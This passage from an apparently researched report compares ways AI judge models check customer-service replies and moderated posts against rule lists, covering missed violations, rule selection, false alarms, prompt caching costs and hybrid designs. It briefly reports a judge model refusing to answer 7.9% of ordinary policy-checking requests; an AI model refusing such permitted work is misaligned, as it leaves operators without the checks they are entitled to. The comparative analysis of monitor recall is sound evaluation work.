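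The danger in this design is that the model never assesses a rule it doesn't select. LPG might treat the shop's reply as an ordinary refund confirmation, select the rules on the refund amount and the return label, and never check the ban on promised dates. Rules that require something are especially easy to overlook. If a reply lacks a case number, nothing in it points to the case-number rule, so a search for relevant rules could miss the one the reply breaks.

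Selecting rules is also risky when they depend on one another, as they do at the second level of *SafePyramid*. Policies at that level average about 29 rules. If the model selects a rule but not its exception, it may flag a text that the exception permits. If it overlooks a rule that makes another stricter under some condition, it may miss a violation.

OpenAI's fast classifiers carry a similar risk, since a violation they miss never reaches the reasoning judge. LPG's selection filters less strictly, because the full list stays in the prompt and the model could still name a rule it skipped earlier. But the selection happens in latent tokens, so an operator who sees a "safe" verdict can't tell how many rules the model considered.

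Li and colleagues don't report how often the model fails to select the violated rule. Their results on the original version of DynaBench give some cause for concern, though. LPG had higher accuracy than DynaGuard-4B (73.9% against 71.8%) but a lower F1 (61.3% against 69.9%). Together, accuracy *a* and F1 score *f* determine how many violations a model caught, as a share of all the texts:

caught = *f*(1 − *a*) / 2(1 − *f*)

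This gives 0.21 for LPG and 0.33 for DynaGuard-4B, so LPG caught about 37% fewer violations. LPG was still more accurate because it raised far fewer false alarms. Li and colleagues suspect that DynaGuard overfitted to this version of the benchmark. On an altered version (the one in the table), with some lists shuffled and some violated rules removed, LPG caught about 14% fewer violations than DynaGuard. Poor selection could explain LPG's misses, but so could a general tendency to answer "safe". Researchers could find out by having the model list the rules it selected, then counting how often the violated one was missing.

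### Noticing a violation and naming the rule

A guardrail model can flag the right text for the wrong reason. Li and colleagues took texts that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the list, which made "safe" the correct answer. Qwen3-4B switched its verdict to safe for 64% of the texts, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B switched for only 36%, so it seems to have relied largely on a general sense of what is harmful, although its designers trained it to apply the rules it receives.

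Mazzoni and Failla measured the two abilities separately in October 2026. They tested Jev and Laya, two decision models, which choose from a list of options or return a probability without writing any text. One of their benchmarks, HateModerate, divides Facebook's hate-speech rules into 41 policies. For each of 3,302 sentences, the model gave a single overall verdict by picking one policy or "no rules broken". They left out sentences that broke more than one policy. In some runs, they also gave the model the five most similar sentences from the training data with the correct decisions. The false-alarm rates in the table follow from the other scores.

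| Model | Added past decisions | Violations flagged | Right policy named | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | no | 98.2% | 27.6% | 68% |
| Jev | yes | 96.5% | 54.3% | 52% |
| Laya | no | 100.0% | 10.4% | 100% |
| Laya | yes | 99.7% | 25.4% | 99% |

With all 41 policies in the prompt, Jev missed fewer than 2% of violations. But it also flagged two-thirds of the compliant sentences, and it identified the right policy for only just over a quarter of the violations. Laya had perfect recall only because it flagged everything.

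Naming the wrong policy may not matter if the company sends every flagged post to a human reviewer. But if it tells users which rule they broke, or sets a different penalty for each rule, Jev's useful recall is 28%. The task is harder than checking the shop's ten rules because all 41 policies concern hate speech, and many sentences could seem to fit several of them.

The errors were in the opposite direction on PluRule, a benchmark of Reddit comments in which each community has its own rules. It pairs a comment that broke a rule with one from the same discussion that didn't. In the six largest communities, Jev flagged 60% of the violations and named the right rule for 37%. Laya flagged 25.2% of the violating comments and 25.5% of the compliant ones, so its verdicts didn't distinguish between the two. Adding five past decisions raised Jev's figures to 74% and 62%, although it also made the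 prompt longer.

The same two models, asked in the same way, flagged too much on one set of rules and too little on another, so a long list doesn't consistently make models flag too much or too little. Neither test included a comparison with one call per rule, so neither shows how much of the error comes from putting the rules together.

Models that can list several violated rules also detect violations more often than they correctly identify the rules broken. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the second model of that name, which reads records of AI agents at work and is designed to list every rule an agent broke. Its largest version flagged 82% of the records that contained a violation but identified only 66% of the violated rules. GPT-5.2 flagged 94% and identified 78%, but it also wrongly flagged about 42% of the compliant records, compared with 3% for AdaGuard.

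### When the violated rule isn't among the options

PluRule also shows how a strict selection of rules can hurt performance. In one setting, Mazzoni and Failla found the five most similar past comments from the same community and offered Jev only the rules those comments had broken, plus the option "no rules broken". In another, they gave it the same past comments but kept the community's complete list of rules.

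| Comments | Options offered | Right rule named | Compliant comments passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test set | all rules | 43.9% | 63.2% |
| Full test set | selected rules | 28.7% | 87.6% |
| Six largest communities | all rules | 62.3% | 67.8% |
| Six largest communities | selected rules | 66.0% | 76.1% |

On the full test set, the share of violations for which Jev named the right rule fell by 15 percentage points with selection. The violated rule was among the options for only about 42% of the violating comments, based on a weighted average of the figures in the paper's appendix across all rule types, so Jev couldn't have scored above 42%. It named the right rule in about two-thirds of the cases where that was possible.

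Despite this loss, the share of all comments that Jev judged correctly rose from 53.6% to 58.2%, because it passed many more compliant comments when it had fewer rules to choose from. A company that looked only at overall accuracy would have adopted the selection step and missed more violations.

Selection helped Jev name the right rule in the six largest communities, which have many more past decisions to draw on. But the share of violations that it flagged under any rule fell slightly there, from 74.4% to 71.7%. How well selection works also depends on the rule. On the full test set, the options included the violated rule 66% of the time when it was about flair (the tags that Reddit users attach to posts), but only 8% of the time when it was about location.

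A company can measure this ceiling before it runs a judge by taking texts with known violations and counting how often its selection step keeps the violated rule. Rules that a text can break by leaving something out should probably go into every prompt.

### The number of rules and the detail in each

Mazzoni and Failla also ran a comparison that changed little besides the length of the list. In the six largest PluRule communities, they removed the rules that no other comment in the data had broken, and added no past decisions to either prompt. With the shorter list, Jev flagged 66.6% of violations instead of 60.4% and named the right rule for 46.5% instead of 37.1%. Its false-alarm rate also fell, from 32% to 28%. In two smaller tests that used only training data to choose which rules to remove, the share of violations flagged rose again, by four and six points.

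This is evidence that irrelevant rules can cause misses. But it compares only two lists, so it doesn't show how misses change as the list grows. The shorter list also contains a hint, because the remaining rules are the ones that moderators enforce. Laya showed the opposite effect, flagging 15% of violations with the shorter list, down from 25% with the longer one.

Feng and colleagues tested a much wider range, from 1 to 100 rules per policy. For policies with 51 to 100 rules, their largest model correctly judged whether a record contained a violation in 88.4% of cases, compared with 89.5% for policies of all lengths. Its exact-match accuracy was 77.2%, compared with 77.1% overall. If errors were independent, a model would need to judge 99.7% of rules correctly to reach that exact-match accuracy on a policy with 75 rules.

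That result is less impressive than it sounds, because most rules in a list of 75 have nothing to do with a given record and the model can easily dismiss them. Half of the records also contain no violations, and the model gets those exactly right by reporting none. Its overall scores imply that it found the exact set of violated rules in only about 57% of the records that contained a violation. The groups also consist of different records, as Feng and colleagues point out, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of adding rules to the same policy. The model had also trained on lists of up to 100 rules, which a general-purpose judge may not have done.

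In *SafePyramid*, the relationship between the rules mattered more than their number. As noted earlier, GPT-5.5 scored almost the same on average whether it read the whole policy or checked one rule per call, but the better method differed by level. On the first level, with about 16 independent rules, it scored 70.7% with the whole policy and 64.5% with one rule per call. On the second level, where rules have exceptions and conditions, it scored 56.8% with the whole policy and 69.9% with one rule per call.

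The result for independent rules is more useful for a company with a simple checklist, and it favors the single call. The comparison is slightly uneven because the scores leave out refusals, and GPT-5.5 refused to answer 7.9% of the time with whole policies and 2.1% with single rules. On the second level, separate calls probably did better in large part because their prompts brought related rules together for the model. Zhang and colleagues got a similar gain without splitting the policy. When they ran Claude Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code, a tool that lets the model work through a task in steps, its score rose from 52.6% to 62.0% on the second level, but by only 1.3 points on independent rules.

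Adding detail to a rule makes the prompt longer but doesn't add a verdict. For example, it's unclear under the shop's ban on promising a refund date whether "usually within a week" is a promise, and one more sentence in the rule could settle that.

Majumdar and colleagues tested this kind of addition in September 2026 with Bluesky's moderation policy. Their shortest prompt, at 242 words, contained only the names and definitions of 11 labels, such as "threat" and "self-harm". Other prompts added the reasons behind the policy, detailed instructions on what each label does and doesn't cover, or both. The longest was about 3,000 words, but the model still chose from the same labels.

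With only the definitions, the models flagged far more posts than people did. The detailed instructions made the prompt twelve times as long, but they roughly halved the share of posts flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%, bringing the models closer to human judgments. A company that shortens each rule to fit more of them into one call may lose more accuracy from vague rules than it would from a long prompt.

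There is less evidence on misses. The researchers who labeled the 1,000 random posts by hand found only 27 unsafe ones, so each post changes a model's recall by almost four percentage points. With the full policy, the best model, Gemini 3.5, caught 18 of the 27.

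## What checking twenty rules one at a time costs

Per-rule checking resends the text with every rule, so its extra cost depends mainly on the text's length. Suppose the shop now checks whole customer conversations, each about 2,000 tokens long, against twenty rules. The judge's instructions take 300 tokens, each rule takes 150, and the judge writes 100 tokens about each rule. For Anthropic's current models, an output token costs five times as much as an input token, so we can express the whole bill in input tokens.

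A bundled call uses 5,300 input tokens (the instructions, the conversation and all twenty rules) and 2,000 output tokens. Each output token costs as much as five input tokens, so the call costs the equivalent of 15,300 input tokens. A per-rule call uses 2,450 input tokens and 100 output tokens, equivalent to 2,950 input tokens. Twenty of these calls cost the equivalent of 59,000 input tokens, or 3.9 times as much as the bundled call.

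In general, let *s* be the length of the instructions, *t* the length of the text, *n* the number of rules, *r* the length of a rule, *o* the output per rule and *p* the price of output relative to input:

bundled = *s* + *t* + *n*(*r* + *p* × *o*)

per-rule = *n*(*s* + *t*) + *n*(*r* + *p* × *o*)

The last term is 13,000 either way. The difference comes from reading the instructions and the text nineteen more times, which adds 19 × 2,300, or 43,700.

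The ratio therefore varies a lot between deployments. For a comment of 15 tokens, per-rule checking costs about 1.4 times as much as checking all the rules at once. For coding-agent records of 49,400 tokens, like those Peng and colleagues gave their judges, it costs 16 times as much. The ratio also rises when the judge writes less. If the shop's judge wrote 5 tokens per rule instead of 100, the ratio would be 8.5.

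The formula assumes the judge writes equally long verdicts in both modes, but judges tend to write more when they see one rule at a time. The three language models that Rao and Callison-Burch tested wrote 41% to 51% more in separate calls. For two of them, the total cost was about 1.8 times as high, with an average of five criteria per text. For the shop, 50% more output would add another 5,000 to the cost of per-rule checking.

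### Paying less to read the same text again

Most of the repeated reading can be made cheap. With *prompt caching*, a provider stores the model's intermediate calculations for the opening of a prompt and charges less when a later prompt begins with exactly the same tokens. If all twenty calls begin with the instructions and the conversation and end with the rule, only the first pays full price for the opening. At a tenth of the price for the other nineteen, the cost is

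(*s* + *t*)(1 + 0.1(*n* − 1)) + *n*(*r* + *p* × *o*)

or 19,670 for the shop. Per-rule checking then costs 1.3 times as much as bundled checking.

Current prices are close to this. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching* and OpenAI's developer guide, storing an opening costs 1.25 times the normal input price on their recent models, and reading it again costs a tenth of the normal price or less. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists cached input at about a thirtieth of the normal price, with no charge for storage. Google Cloud advertises a 90% discount, but Google's *Context caching* sets a minimum of 4,096 tokens for Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the shop's opening of 2,300 tokens is too short to qualify. The table applies these terms to the shop and keeps the output price at five times the input price throughout.

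| Model | Price of a cached token | Cost of per-rule checking | Compared with bundled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, without caching | – | 59,000 | 3.9 times |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | opening too short | 59,000 | 3.9 times |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10% | 20,245 | 1.3 times |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra | 5% | 18,060 | 1.2 times |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.5% | 16,968 | 1.1 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.2% | 16,690 | 1.1 times |

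The discount depends on the order of the prompt. If the rule comes before the conversation, the prompts stop matching at the first word of the rule, and everything after that is charged at full price in every call. Rao and Callison-Burch had this problem because *Autorubric*, the framework they used, puts the criterion before the text, even though it relies on caching to offset the cost of separate calls. The cache covered the fixed instructions, but OpenAI charged at least full price for the text in all but three of 5,003 requests to GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-priced model. It charged extra because it applied its higher storage price to openings that no later request could reuse. For the shop, that would raise the cost of per-rule checking from 59,000 to 71,250.

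Putting the conversation before the rule doesn't always let the next call reuse the stored text. By default, OpenAI's recent models store the prompt up to the end of the latest message. If that message contains both the conversation and the first rule, the stored prompt includes the rule and doesn't match the next call, which checks a different one. The operator then has to mark the end of the conversation as the place to stop storing. Anthropic's automatic setting has the same problem.

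Bundled checking can use caching too, which makes separate calls compare less favorably. The shop's instructions and rules, 3,300 tokens in total, are the same for every conversation. If they come first and conversations arrive often enough to keep the cache active, a bundled call costs the equivalent of about 12,330 full-price tokens, with cached tokens billed at 10%. Per-rule checking then costs 1.6 times as much instead of 1.3. OpenAI recommends this order in its example of an AI judge, with the rubric first and the conversation last. The order works well for a bundled judge, but a per-rule judge that used it would lose the caching discount on the conversation.

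### Waiting time and rate limits

Twenty calls cost more than one, but they can finish sooner if they run in parallel, because a model writes its output one token at a time. Suppose the shop's judge takes half a second to start and then writes 100 tokens a second. If each verdict is 100 tokens long, a bundled call takes 20.5 seconds to start and write all twenty, and twenty parallel calls take about 1.5 seconds.

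*Using a multi-threaded prompt architecture to speed up LLM Judge evaluation* (2025), a blog post, measured a smaller gain. A judge scored 64 chatbot answers on six qualities, either in one call or in six parallel calls. The parallel calls took 38% less time at the median. They didn't cut the time to a sixth, partly because the judge wrote much more about each quality in separate calls, averaging about 210 tokens per call, compared with 518 for all six qualities in the combined call. The test didn't measure accuracy. It also ran all the combined calls before the parallel ones, so a change in server load could have affected the result. Rao and Callison-Burch also timed both modes, but they often sent two to four times as many requests at once when checking criteria separately, so their times don't isolate the effect of splitting.

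The shop has to wait for the slowest of its twenty calls. If one call in a hundred is delayed, about 18% of conversations will have at least one delayed call. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, half of the requests to GPT-5.6 Terra took no more than 2 seconds, but the slowest took 31.5 seconds. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the median was 7.5 seconds and the maximum was almost ten minutes.

Sending all the calls at once can also prevent them from using the cache, because Anthropic makes a stored opening available only after the first response has started. If the shop sent twenty calls to Claude Haiku 5.5 at once, it could be charged the storage price for each one, and the total would be 70,500, more than without caching. The shop can avoid this by sending one call, waiting for the answer to begin, and then sending the other nineteen, which adds about half a second at the assumed speed.

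Rate limits restrict how many conversations the shop can check per minute. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists Start tier limits of 4,000 requests, 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Bundled checking reaches the output limit at 200 conversations a minute. Per-rule checking reaches the input limit at about 40 without caching, but can also handle 200 with it, because Anthropic doesn't count tokens read from the cache. OpenAI and Google do count them, so per-rule checking uses about nine times as much of their input allowance as bundled checking, even when caching lowers its price.

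Bursts of requests can cause errors even when the total for the minute is within the limit. Anthropic may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one a second, and it also restricts how quickly a customer's token use can grow. A shop that checks conversations overnight can avoid both problems by spreading out its requests.

### How false alarms add up

The price per conversation leaves out the cost of acting on the verdicts. If a judge wrongly flags each rule in 1% of compliant texts, and its errors are independent, the chance that a compliant text is flagged at least once is

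1 − 0.99^*n*

The judge would wrongly flag about 18% of compliant conversations with twenty rules and 39% with fifty. Suppose the shop had fifty rules and checked 1,000 conversations, of which 20 contained one violation each. A judge with 90% recall would catch 18 of them but would also flag about 387 of the 980 compliant conversations. A reviewer would have to read more than twenty compliant conversations for every real violation the judge found. To flag only 5% of compliant conversations, the judge would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.26% per rule with twenty rules and 0.10% with fifty.

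The same arithmetic applies to bundled checking because it depends on the number of verdicts, not the number of calls. But the two modes can have different false-alarm rates, and a halo effect may concentrate more of the bundled judge's errors in the same texts.

A comparison of recall should therefore hold the false-alarm rate per conversation constant. Suppose separate calls catch 90% of violations with a false-alarm rate of 1% per rule, while a bundled call catches 85% with a rate of 0.3%. With twenty rules and independent errors, the separate calls would flag about 18% of compliant conversations and the bundled call about 6%. If its prompt told the judge to flag doubtful cases, the bundled call might catch as many violations as the separate calls with the same number of false alarms.

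To make the comparison fair, researchers could have the judge give the probability that each rule was broken instead of a yes or no. They could then set a separate threshold for each mode so that both flag, say, 5% of compliant texts, and compare how many violations each catches. The thresholds should be set on different texts from those in the final comparison, or they will fit that sample too closely.

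### What else the same money could buy

Even if per-rule checking has higher recall, the shop might get more from spending the extra money on a better bundled judge. That amount depends on caching. Without caching, the shop could run the bundled prompt three times for 45,900, less than the 59,000 for separate calls. With caching on Claude Sonnet 5.5, separate calls cost only 2,760 more than one bundled call, which would buy about 28 more tokens of reasoning per rule in the bundled call.

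At current prices, checking 1,000 conversations in bundled mode with Claude Opus 5.5 would cost about $61. Checking them with separate calls to the cheaper Sonnet 5.5 would cost about $118 without caching and $36 with it. The shop could therefore use the stronger model without spending more only if it can't cache the conversation.

None of the available studies compares recall at equal cost, but several test what the alternatives, such as longer reasoning, add. When Rao and Callison-Burch raised the reasoning effort of three judges that were checking one criterion at a time, the cost rose by 25%, 33% and 108%, but each judge's overall accuracy changed by at most half a point. Pan and colleagues, however, found a gain of 7 to 9 points when judges wrote some reasoning rather than none. More reasoning might help a bundled judge more, because it has twenty rules to cover.

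A more expensive model doesn't always help either. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) tested judges on 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 graded no better than the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. On RubricEval, Qwen2.5-32B scored 77% when it checked each criterion in a separate call, while GPT-4.1 scored 70% when it checked them together in one call, although the way the benchmark selected its cases favors separate calls.

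Repeating the bundled call can correct only errors that vary from run to run. If a judge had an independent 80% chance of catching a violation on each run, a majority vote over three runs would catch about 90% of violations. If it missed the same 20% every time, the vote would still catch only 80%. Rao and Callison-Burch found that repeating an identical bundled request changed 7% to 14% of the verdicts, so a vote would have some errors to correct. But in the exam study, averaging three gradings did not change any of the main results.

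Using several different models has the same limit. In the exam study, a panel of six judges was no more reliable than a panel of two. In Rao and Callison-Burch's bundled runs, the median verdict of three language models was less accurate than the best single judge on all nine test sets, drawn from seven benchmarks.

The shop could instead flag a rule if any of the three runs flags it. This can only raise recall, but it also increases false alarms. If each run wrongly flags each of the twenty rules 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, the shop would flag about 45% of compliant conversations.

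These studies mostly measured accuracy or agreement on grades. A method could catch more rare violations while barely changing either, so they don't show whether paying for separate calls would improve recall.

### Designs between one call and twenty

The shop can also choose a design between one call and twenty. The table compares some of these, priced for Claude Haiku 5.5 with caching. It assumes a program can check six of the twenty rules and that the two-pass design rechecks an average of four rules per conversation. The last column gives a violation each design could still miss.

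| Design | Without caching | With the conversation cached | Possible miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twenty rules in one call | 15,300 | 15,300 | a promised date in an otherwise good reply |
| Four groups of five rules | 22,200 | 16,565 | a promised date, after the other refund rules have passed |
| Six rules by program, the rest in one call | 11,400 | 11,400 | a case number that belongs to another customer |
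| Six rules by program, the rest one per call | 41,300 | 14,965 | the same wrong case number |
| All rules in one call, then four rechecked | 27,100 | 19,395 | blame on the courier that the first pass confidently clears |
| One rule per call | 59,000 | 20,245 | a discount that is banned only by a condition in another rule |

Checking rules in small groups limits how many verdicts can influence one another. It can also keep a rule together with its exceptions, which seemed to help GPT-5.5 with the interdependent rules in *SafePyramid*. But a group of refund rules puts similar verdicts side by side, so a judge that has just approved the refund amount may pass the promised date too. If an exception ends up in another group, the judge can't apply it. Five rules per group is only a guess, since none of these studies shows at what number a judge starts to miss more violations.

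Program checks are the cheapest improvement. A program can count the words in a reply, look for a case number at the end and search for known internal codes, and its accuracy doesn't depend on how many other rules are being checked. If programs handle six of the rules and the conversation is cached, the shop can check the other fourteen one at a time for slightly less than the cost of one bundled call on all twenty. But a program misses whatever its author didn't anticipate, such as a new internal code. It also can't tell whether a case number is the right one unless it can look it up in the shop's records.

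The two-pass design checks all the rules in one call, then rechecks any serious or doubtful ones in separate calls. Rechecking only the rules that the first pass flagged would remove false alarms but never recover a miss, so the shop also has to recheck rules it passed with doubt, and it should recheck serious rules whatever the first verdict. To get the caching discount, both passes must begin with the same instructions and conversation. Even then, this design saves only about 4% compared with checking every rule separately, so it is worthwhile mainly when caching isn't available. It is also slower, because the second pass has to wait for the first.

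Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a similar arrangement. Jev, an inexpensive decision model, judged all the criteria in one request, and a language model then decided the criteria on which Jev's confidence was lowest. On a set of chemistry exam answers, this matched the best language model at 6.6% of its cost when the language model in the second step received only the low-confidence criteria. The cost rose to 57% when that model had to reread the whole rubric for every answer with a low-confidence criterion.

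The savings were much larger than the gains in accuracy. Across benchmarks and judging modes, a Jev-first arrangement beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with the threshold chosen in hindsight. When Jev was confident but wrong, the language models repeated its wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with the about 50% expected if their errors had been independent. A second judge would therefore have corrected few of those cases.

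When the first pass confidently clears a violation, no later step checks it. The same is true of OpenAI's fast classifiers and of any step that selects the relevant rules. The shop can estimate how many violations it misses this way by having people label a random sample of the conversations that passed. A second AI judge would be cheaper, but it would miss many of the same violations.
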